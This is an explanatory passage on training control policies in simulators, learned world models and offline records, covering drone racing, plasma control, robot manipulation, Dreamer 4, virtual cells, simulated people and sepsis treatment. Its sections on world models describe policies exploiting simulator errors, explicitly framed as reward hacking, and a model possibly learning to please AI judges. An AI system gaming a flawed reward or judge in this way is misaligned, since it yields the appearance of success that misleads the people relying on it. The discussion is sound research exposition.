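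Kaufmann and colleagues trained their drone policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own position estimates, fitted models to the differences, and added these models to the simulator as corrections. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of corrections made almost no difference.

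The team also compared this approach with others in a more realistic simulator. A policy trained with randomisation alone did not complete a single lap when either the flight physics or the sensor noise was realistic. The comparison was not entirely fair, because only the team's own policy had learned from real flights. The other methods improved when given the same data on sensor noise, but none completed the track reliably. Learned corrections require real data, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect, and they often fail outside the conditions where that data was collected. The drone's corrections came from data collected on the same track where it later raced.

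### A hand, a plasma and a drone

The table compares the three projects. Its last column mixes different kinds of results because the plasma experiments measured how closely the plasma followed its target rather than how often attempts succeeded.

| Project | Simulated practice | Real data used | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube hand, 2019 | About 13,000 years | Recordings of the hand's movements, to adjust the simulator | All of a full scramble in 20% of 10 trials, at least half of it in 60% |
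| Plasma control, 2022 | 5,000 simulators in parallel, usually for 1 to 3 days | Delays, noise and plasma properties from earlier experiments | Typical error in the plasma's shape 0.75 cm, against an aim of 2 cm |
| Drone racing, 2023 | 120 million steps | About 50 seconds of flight for the corrections, and other flight data for the aerodynamics | 15 wins in 25 races |

An ordinary program worked out the moves to solve the puzzle, and the robot hand carried them out with its fingers. The scramble in the test took 43 rotations and flips, which explains how a quite skilful hand could fail so often. If it succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time, it would complete all 43 in only 20 percent of trials. It also had help from sensors inside the cube, and never completed the full sequence using cameras alone. Yet it could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its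 fingers tied together, neither of which was part of its training.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, for research on nuclear fusion. The policy trained by Degrave and colleagues controlled all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. Without further training on the real machine, it held the plasma in several shapes that interest physicists and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. One second of control takes 10,000 decisions, far too many for the simulation lemma to guarantee anything.

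The drone, Swift, raced against three human champions and won most of its races against each of them. The champions had a week to practise on the track. Of Swift's ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Human pilots could fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift's training had not covered this. Swift also depended on the track looking the same as it had in training, so a change of lighting could have made it fail.

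### Simulation-trained robots in 2025 and 2026

Training robots to walk is now a fairly routine use of simulators. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training a human-shaped robot to walk in that time on one graphics card. Thousands of simulated robots practised on rough ground while the simulator pushed them. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its tasks for such robots, including standing up and dancing, carried over to real hardware. The researchers judged this by watching the robots, so there is no success rate. The main problems during development were motors that behaved differently from the simulated ones, inaccurate simulation of contact, and policies that required movements the real motors could not make.

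Results for handling objects vary much more. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five models succeeded in only 25 percent of attempts with a real robot arm. It placed a banana on a plate four times out of ten, poured from a scoop into a bowl three times, and hung a mug on a rack once. These models learned by imitating simulated demonstrations, not by trial and error. The tasks ranked in much the same order of difficulty in the simulator, where hanging up a mug was also hard, so the sim-to-real gap does not fully explain the failures.

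Some of the best results come from systems that learn only part of the job in simulation. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a learned policy makes the high-level decisions about pushing and turning objects, while a conventional controller plans the movements. Most objects reached their targets in every pushing trial. On a harder repositioning task, the system succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single network that did everything and zero for the conventional controller alone. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote the high-level control programs for a humanoid robot, which relied on external cameras for exact positions and on an existing controller for its movements. The best programs for two tasks succeeded in 14 of 15 and 10 of 15 trials, close to their results in simulation. Other programs succeeded less often on the real robot than in simulation,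 mostly because contact and the robot's response to commands were different.

In *FetchMan* (2026), a robot walked to an object and picked it up using only the cameras on its head and wrists. It succeeded 73.3 percent of the time with no real-world training data. The choice of image-processing network mattered more on the real robot than in simulation. Replacing the network with another popular one cut success in simulation from 67 to 42 percent, but the real robot then failed the full task every time.

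Simulated data can also be better than real data when it covers more situations. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's control model did about as well after learning from 100 simulated demonstrations as from 100 real ones. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the position of the table, or the object and its destination, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. Because the amounts of data were unequal, this does not show that a simulated demonstration is as useful as a real one, but a simulator makes it much easier to produce the additional demonstrations.

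### Why some physics transfers better

Flight and magnetic control transfer well from simulation because a few equations cover most of what happens, and engineers can measure the constants in them. The equations need not be complete. Kaufmann and colleagues found the air's forces on a drone hard to derive from basic physics, so they fitted simple formulas to flight data. The plasma simulator left out how heat and current spread through the plasma, and represented the result with a few numbers that varied from run to run. This was enough to control the plasma's shape, though Degrave and colleagues think optimising its overall performance would take a more complete simulator.

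Contact is harder to simulate because its effects are abrupt and depend on tiny details. A Rubik's Cube has 26 pieces that press and rub against each other. When Akkaya and colleagues simulated it with perfectly square pieces, it jammed too easily, so they had to cut about 1.4 millimetres off the edges. They relied on randomisation instead of trying to match a real cube's friction exactly. Walking also involves contact, but it tolerates larger errors. A foot that lands a centimetre off target will usually still support the robot, but a finger a centimetre off may miss the handle of a mug.

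The rules for cloth and turbulent fluids are mostly known, but applying them takes a lot of computation. A shirt can fold in countless ways, and every fold creates new places where the fabric touches itself. Fast-moving water contains swirls of many sizes, and the small ones affect the large ones. An accurate simulator may be too slow to run millions of attempts, while a fast one leaves out details that success may depend on. Faster computers and better approximations can reduce this problem.

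### People and institutions

More computing power would not produce a comparable simulator of a company, an election or a peace negotiation. A simulated cube falls correctly because the same laws apply to every cube, but nobody knows laws that predict what a particular minister will do after an ultimatum, or how customers will respond to a product that does not yet exist. Some institutions do have exact written rules, so a program can compute the tax due on any income, but it cannot compute how people will rearrange their affairs after a tax rise.

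Programmers can still simulate voters or firms, but the rules will be partly guesswork, and the usual remedies for a faulty simulator work badly here. A government cannot repeat a decision under identical conditions, as engineers can when they send a robot hand the same commands many times and record what it does. Randomisation helps only if the simulated versions cover what really happens, and with people nobody knows which quantities to vary or by how much. Learned corrections need real measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues got up to a thousand useful ones from 50 seconds of flight, but a country may hold only one general election in four years, and by the next one the parties and the issues have changed.

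People also respond to the policy itself, unlike the air a drone flies through. A rival firm that notices a successful pricing strategy, for example, will try to counter it. A designer could include clever rivals in the simulator, but would have to guess what they want and know. Trial and error would then favour whatever strategy best exploits those guesses, just as it favours answers that exploit a faulty reward model. Instead of guessing the rules, the designer could have a program learn them from records of what people have done, but the simulator would then depend on what those records contain.

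## Practising in a simulator learned from data

When nobody can write down the rules of a system, developers can try to train a neural network to learn them from recordings. This network, called a world model, takes in what has happened so far and an action, and predicts what happens next. It needs no equations, so it can in principle imitate anything that a camera or another instrument can record, including cloth, traffic and living cells. But its predictions are unreliable where the recordings leave something out, and these predictions can look as convincing as its accurate ones.

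### Training a world model

Suppose engineers have recordings of a robot arm that include the camera image at each moment, the motor command that came next, and whether the task succeeded. They can train a neural network to predict the next image from the images so far and the next command. The training program compares each prediction with the recorded image and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This is pretraining applied to video. The network can also learn to predict the reward from the same recordings.

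Practice then starts from a recorded image. The policy chooses a command, the world model predicts the resulting image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next command. After a number of steps, the predicted reward scores the imagined attempt and RL updates the policy, while the real arm stays still. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares this method to training language models. One drawback is that it is slow, because a large network must generate an image for every imagined step.

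### Diamonds from recordings alone

In the video game Minecraft, players dig and build in a world made of blocks. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, because players must use each tool to gather the material for a better one. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the Dreamer system found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. It learned by playing the game itself, but learning by acting in the real world would be slow and often unsafe for a half-trained robot.

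Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took the game away. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, and did not play the real game until the researchers tested it. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, using a log of events in the recordings, such as a player obtaining a certain item.
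3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded moments, with a penalty for moving too far from the way the players had acted.

Dreamer 4 got a diamond in 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long test games, or about seven. No earlier system had done this from recordings alone. Success rates on the earlier steps are better evidence that practice helped. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that only imitated the players. Imagined practice helped most on the hardest steps. The researchers gave the system a fixed sequence of intermediate goals, so it did not have to work out the overall plan.

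A person also tested the world model directly by playing inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best of the earlier models. In Oasis, after the player placed a few blocks, large structures appeared that the player had not built. This is probably because people who place a few blocks usually place more, so a network can predict a growing wall fairly well without using the player's actions. That is good enough for predicting a typical recording, but training a policy requires a model that predicts what the policy's own actions will change.

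Dreamer 4 learned the effects of actions from few examples. With action records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved at least 85 percent of the accuracy gain that the full set of records provided. In another experiment, the researchers supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and the model achieved 76 to 80 percent of the gain in two other regions that look very different. It had seen videos of those regions, however, and a model trained without those videos made poor predictions there.

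### Genie 3 and the Waymo World Model

Dreamer 4 simulates a single game. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a written description and lets the user move around in it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the system produces 24 high-definition images a second, stays consistent for a few minutes, and can recall details from up to a minute earlier. They had an AI agent called SIMA pursue goals in the generated worlds, but they do not report its success rates or whether practice there improved its performance elsewhere.

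The model's stated limitations matter a good deal for training. An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions itself, and the model has trouble simulating several independent agents interacting and cannot reproduce a real place accurately. A few minutes is enough for picking up a cup, but it is short for many jobs.

The self-driving company Waymo adapted Genie 3 to build the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo's cars have recorded very few rare events, but Genie 3 has learned from an enormous variety of other videos (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can therefore test the driving software in simulated encounters with a tornado or an elephant. They can also start from a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

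The announcement demonstrates these abilities with videos. It does not measure how closely the simulated events match real ones, or how much practice in them improves driving on real roads. Comparing a simulated tornado with a real one would be difficult. A simulated elephant could still be useful for testing whether the software brakes for a large unfamiliar object, even if it doesn't behave exactly like a real one. Accuracy matters more for the "what if" drives, because their results depend on how the other drivers would have reacted.

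### How a policy exploits the errors

Suppose a kitchen robot has to fill a glass from a jug as fast as possible without spilling. In the recordings, people tilted the jug 10 to 40 degrees, and a steeper tilt always filled the glass faster. A world model that continues this pattern might make the following predictions (the numbers are invented).

| Tilt | In the recordings? | Predicted result | Real result |
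|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | Yes | Full in 6 seconds | Full in 6 seconds |
| 40° | Yes | Full in 3 seconds | Full in 3 seconds |
| 50° | No | Full in 2.4 seconds | Full in 2.4 seconds |
| 80° | No | Full in 1.5 seconds | Water all over the counter |

The model's predictions are correct for every tilt in the recordings, so a test on similar recordings would reveal no errors. A robot that imitated people would never tilt the jug by 80 degrees, but RL would settle on that angle because it searches for the fastest way to fill the glass.

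The more plans a policy compares, the more likely it is to find one for which the model wrongly predicts a perfect result. If the model makes this error for one plan in a thousand, a policy that compares ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan. A policy that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it over plans that really work.

Engineers could let the robot try 80 degrees once and add the spill to the recordings. But the policy might then try 70 degrees, so each correction may take another real attempt. Engineers could instead penalise actions that are rare in the recordings. The robot would then stay at a safe 40 degrees and never discover that 50 degrees works better, like people in the "hot stove" effect.

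*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, as with 80 and 40 degrees. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when a learner can choose from a large, continuous range of policies, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or rates them all equally. It also shows that every such case can be restated as reward hacking. The result is less severe than it may sound, because even a tiny reversal between two nearly equal policies counts. Under a relaxed definition, the paper uses the simulation lemma to derive a horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

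*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a world model ranks several policies in the same order as real trials do, since a model can produce convincing video and still get the order wrong. But this check covers only the policies tested, and training will produce new ones.

### Robots that practise in generated video

Several research groups in 2026 used generated video to improve robot policies that had first learned by imitation. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a robot grasps an object in the generated video, but the same attempt fails in reality. The paper gives two reasons why such errors grow. The world model builds each prediction on its own earlier images, so small mistakes accumulate. Also, as the policy improves, it starts to act differently from the policy that produced the recordings the world model was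 trained on.

Their system addresses the first problem by starting some imagined attempts near a decisive moment, such as the point where an earlier attempt went wrong. It addresses the second by collecting new real attempts with the improved policy partway through training and using them to update the world model.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with a hand-written simulator standing in for the real world. Every method could use 2,500 attempts for each group of tasks. RL directly on those attempts raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 44.6 percent. Using them to train the world model, then practising inside it, raised the rate to 69.5 percent. An earlier world-model method without their safeguards reached 50.9 percent. A world model can get considerably more out of a limited number of attempts, provided safeguards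 keep its errors in check.

On real robots, results depended heavily on the robot and the task. A Franka arm's average success on three tasks, including picking up a banana and opening a drawer, rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent. A less precise arm's average rose only from 15.5 to 28.9 percent, and the arm still folded a towel in just 20 percent of trials.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and train another network to recognise unreliable video. It gives each short piece of imagined video a score H, from 0 for reliable to 1 for unreliable, which reduces the reward:

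adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × predicted reward

If α is 0.3 and H is 0.5, the policy gets 15 percent less reward. The best α was 0.3 for two groups of tasks and 1 for a third, where the video deteriorated more. A penalty that is too strong also discards useful practice. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the number of successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials. This difference could easily be luck, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

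Recordings also tend to show only one action in each situation, so a network can fit them without learning what a different action would have led to. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations and changed them slightly, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. They ran each changed version to see whether it failed, then compared the outcome with a published world model's prediction.

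On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model rated 79 percent of 484 real failures as likely successes. Given one success and one failure, it rated the success higher only about half the time. After Xu and colleagues trained it on other demonstrations that they had changed and run in the same way, it rated 30 percent of the failures as likely successes and rated the success higher 74 percent of the time. In two tests on a real robot arm, 33 percent of failures looked like successes after training on changed demonstrations, compared with 90 percent after training on successes alone.

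The model learned much less from the same number of ordinary failures, collected by letting a policy attempt the tasks, than from the changed demonstrations. This is plausibly because an ordinary failure differs from a success in many ways, while a changed demonstration shows the effect of one particular change. Training on the changed demonstrations also made the model mistake more successes for failures (38 percent, up from 31), and it did not improve the robot's own success rate, which was already above 95 percent.

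*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a less optimistic world model. Its final training used only successful demonstrations, but it still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. To be useful for training a policy, however, the failures must also follow from the actions that would really cause them.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy gets into. The most direct remedy is to update the world model during training, but each update requires new attempts in the real world. A world model therefore reduces but does not eliminate the need for real attempts, and is most useful where a few thousand attempts are practical but a few million are not.

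### Virtual cells

Biologists would like a similar simulator for cells, to find promising drugs without testing every candidate in a laboratory. A single experiment can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells, and several groups have pretrained large networks, known as foundation models, on measurements from millions of cells. But most of these measurements show cells as they normally are, and a drug designer needs to know what would happen after an intervention, such as switching a gene off.

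Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models on this task. In one experiment, biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The simplest method they were compared with added up the changes that each gene caused on its own. If one gene raised a measurement by 2 units and the other by 3, this method predicted that the pair would raise it by 5.

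Every deep model made substantially larger errors than simply adding the separate effects of altering each of the two genes. Addition can't predict interactions, which are pairs whose joint effect differs from that sum, and biologists most want to discover these. But the deep models predicted interactions no better than a formula that always predicted an unchanged cell. For the effect of altering a gene that was new to the models, none consistently beat the average of the effects in the training data.

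Pretraining on ordinary cells helped a simple linear model only slightly, but pretraining on interventions in a different type of cell helped more, and that version consistently beat all the other models. This fits the robot results, where a world model learned more from demonstrations with one deliberate change than from ordinary failures. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other researchers found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the leading deep models, and *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

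*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can score well and still be of little use. The study compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. When the models predicted the effects of altering genes they had not seen altered, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95 in most datasets. The correlation was highest for interventions with the least effect, because a cell that has hardly changed still looks like an ordinary cell. If an intervention affects 100 of 19,000 genes, predicting no change is correct for about 99.5 percent of genes.

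When Li and colleagues scored the predicted change instead, the pattern reversed, and the models did better on interventions with large effects. PerturbNet was the best method for identifying which genes would change. Foundation models tended to predict something close to the average response. No method reliably predicted how a known intervention would affect a new type of cell. Drug developers often need this prediction because early tests rarely use the patient's own tissue.

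Researchers still disagree about whether foundation models will overcome this. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* calls the question open and cites some recent comparisons in which they beat simple methods on certain measures. More data from interventions would probably help, but the 19,264 genes measured in the experiment with 124 pairs form about 186 million possible pairs, so a model will have to generalise from a tiny share of them.

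### Simulated people

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have said, so they are an obvious starting point for simulating people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. When the model answered a standard social survey as a participant, it matched that person's answers 85 percent as well as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, the model would match 68 percent.

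Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with the people they represented in 19 studies. The correlation between their answers was only about 0.2, and the twins were hardly more accurate than simulations without the same personal detail. As with cells, a prediction can often come close by giving the typical answer, but the correlation is low because the twins miss much of what makes people's answers differ.

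Researchers now also train language models specifically to behave like people. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model play roles such as a chatbot user, a student or a character in a novel. An AI judge scored each attempt and wrote a criticism, the model tried again using the criticism, and the RL algorithm GRPO trained it on both attempts. Across ten tests, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.663 for OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. GRPO without the written criticism reached 0.678, so ordinary RL accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

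The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the smaller model, which had practised on similar tasks. Some tests have a known answer, such as the wrong answer a student with a particular misunderstanding would give. There the smaller model scored 0.56 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.57. In other tests an AI judge rates how believable a conversation is, so the smaller model may partly have learned what AI judges rate as believable.

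Developers want simulated users because real ones are too slow and too few for RL. A simulated customer can hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot in an afternoon. But Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that simulated people are too much alike, have different biases from real people and are sometimes unrealistically capable. A chatbot trained with them will learn to suit them. For example, if the simulated customers never lose patience, nothing in training will discourage the chatbot from asking ten questions before it gives an answer.

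The chatbot will also try things that no company has tried before, and records of past conversations don't show how people would respond to them. Park and colleagues have some evidence on whether a simulation can predict such responses. Their simulated participants reproduced the results of four out of five experiments, the same four that real participants reproduced. But all five experiments had already been published, so the language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. A stricter test would use the simulation to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it with real people.

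## Learning from records when new trials are not possible

A hospital can't test a half-trained policy on its patients, and no simulator is accurate enough to replace them. But hospitals keep records of what doctors did and how each patient fared, often for tens of thousands of patients. Offline learning means learning a policy from existing records without making new attempts, so it harms no patients. The basic difficulty is that a record shows what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after a different one.

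In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that overrates a drug will prescribe it, get poor results and stop. An offline learner never gets this correction. Its developers also have to judge the finished policy using old records, in which doctors were following a different policy.

### Importance weighting

The standard way to do this is to count some records more than others. Suppose doctors treated 1,000 similar patients. They gave 200 a high dose, and 150 of these survived (75 percent). They gave the other 800 a low dose, and 560 survived (70 percent). A new policy would give each dose half the time. High-dose patients are too rare in the records to represent this policy, so each of them has to count for more:

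weight = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the doctors' policy)

A high-dose patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a low-dose patient gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted number of survivors is 150 × 2.5 + 560 × 0.625 = 725, so the new policy's estimated survival rate is 72.5 percent, which is halfway between the survival rates for the two doses, as expected.

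To see why this works in general, let e(a) be the new policy's probability of choosing action a, b(a) the doctors' probability, and R(a) the average outcome. The new policy's average outcome is

Σ e(a) R(a) = Σ b(a) × [e(a)/b(a)] × R(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the doctors' own patients, with each outcome multiplied by its weight. The formula fails if b(a) is zero for an action that the new policy would take.

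When treatment involves several decisions, a record's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. Most learned policies recommend a single action in each situation, so they give every other action zero probability. If the doctor chose a different action even once, the whole record's weight is zero. The table shows how many of 17,000 records remain useful if the new policy agrees with the doctors half the time at each decision.

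| Decisions per patient | Share of records that follow the new policy throughout | Expected number out of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 8,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 531 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 17 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.5 |

With 15 decisions, the expected number of matching patients among 17,000 is about 0.5. If there is one matching patient, that record has a weight of 32,768. The estimated survival rate is then 193 percent if the patient lived and zero if the patient died. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias. With this variant, the estimated survival rate would stay between 0 and 100 percent but still depend on that one patient.

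### Actions missing from the records

Offline learning needs coverage, meaning that the records must contain the actions the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Poor coverage can produce misleading recommendations. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on records of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. Because the records contained almost no cases of minimal treatment, the algorithm estimated that it might work better than the treatments with known poor results.

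A few lucky cases can have the same effect. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the concern that, among severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results while rare ones may have high but noisy estimates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients survived on the usual treatment and 4 of 5 survived on a rare one. A learner that compares averages will choose the rare treatment because its survival rate was 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for the usual one.

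Pessimistic methods avoid this by lowering the estimates for actions that have little data behind them. One simple rule subtracts twice the typical random error from each average. The usual treatment then scores 57 percent and the rare one 44, so the learner stays with the usual one. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, similarly lowers the estimated value of actions that are uncommon in the records. Other methods let the learner choose only among actions that doctors took in similar situations. Like the robot that kept to a safe 40-degree tilt, a learner using these methods can miss a better option.

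Even records that cover the relevant situations and actions well do not guarantee success. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a learner that has such records and whose set of candidate formulas includes the true long-term value of every action. In ordinary prediction, comparable conditions are enough to learn from a manageable number of examples. The paper proves that for some offline RL problems they are not enough, whatever method the learner uses. This worst-case result applies to records cut into separate steps and leaves open whether complete histories would avoid the problem.

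### Hidden reasons for treatment

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, a problem called confounding. They give more of a drug to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so a drug that saves lives can appear to increase deaths. An analyst can compare patients whose recorded condition was the same, but a doctor may have reacted to something nobody wrote down, such as how grey a patient looked. Importance weights have the same weakness, because the analyst has to estimate the probability of each treatment choice from the recorded information. More records of the same kind won't help, and Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder.

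Confounding can also enter through the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Rhee trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. With one version of the reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), on a scale where full recovery and death are about 1.4 apart.

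Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar correction to the penalty for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. The correction probably also removes some real benefit, about a quarter by Rhee's estimate, but the gain fell by three quarters. The main algorithm, conservative Q-learning, is pessimistic, but this did not prevent the false result. Pessimism guards against overvaluing rare actions, while a common action can look good only because doctors prefer to use it on healthier patients.

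### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment strategies from medical records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give.

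The system learned from 80 percent of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. For every four-hour period, it used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Patients averaged about 14 periods each, so there were only about ten examples, on average, for each pairing of a state with a dose combination.

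Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated its median value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given. Patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

Gottesman and colleagues had already found reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. Their group, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had studied a similar system trained on records from the same hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy recommended. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action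 matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

One form of weighted importance sampling gave its highest estimate to the policy of never treating anyone. That estimate relied only on patients whom doctors had left untreated, and they were healthier to begin with. A simulator learned from the records produced an even more optimistic estimate of about 70 for the learned policy, although saving every patient after a stay of average length would have been worth only about 50.

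In the AI Clinician's results, mortality was lowest when doctors gave doses close to those it recommended, but this is also weak evidence that its advice was good. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, they got a similar curve even for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any. The curves were similar because large gaps mostly occurred when doctors had given large doses, which they did for the sickest patients.

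The recommendations also depended on arbitrary details of the computation. In a simplified version with 100 patient states, Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the patients from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician's own results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They rebuilt the system and described a patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. Their explanation was that when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. A policy that would have acted differently gets almost no weight for that patient, so choosing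 differently from the doctors in hard cases can keep those deaths from lowering its score.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked example. They agreed that weighting makes the no-drug policy look good by selecting healthy patients, but argued that this couldn't explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also excluded actions that doctors rarely took. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment.

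The reply is persuasive about the rebuilt system, because one patient's chart from another model proves little. It is less persuasive about coverage. If doctors take the recommended action 5 percent of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will receive it three times in a row. A policy can also benefit from selection without resembling the no-drug policy, if it agrees with doctors more often about patients who are likely to recover. Both sides agreed that the system should not treat anyone yet, and Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

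### Sepsis research since then

*From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review that discusses the AI Clinician, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with little use in live treatment. Clinical trials offer some indirect evidence on the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recent trials leave open whether early fluids should be generous or restrictive. This does not refute the AI Clinician, which was supposed to tailor doses to the patient, because a trial of one strategy for everybody doesn't test tailored dosing.

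In a more recent study of a narrower question, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. In records from 227 other hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment matched the policy.

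Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways but acknowledged that it could remain, because all their evidence came from records. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) attributes survival mainly to how ill patients were when they started the drug, rather than to the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the results don't show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

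A randomised trial is comparing a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists July 2026 as its completion date and July 2027 as the deadline for reporting results. The trial should help to settle whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, although it doesn't test the learned policy.

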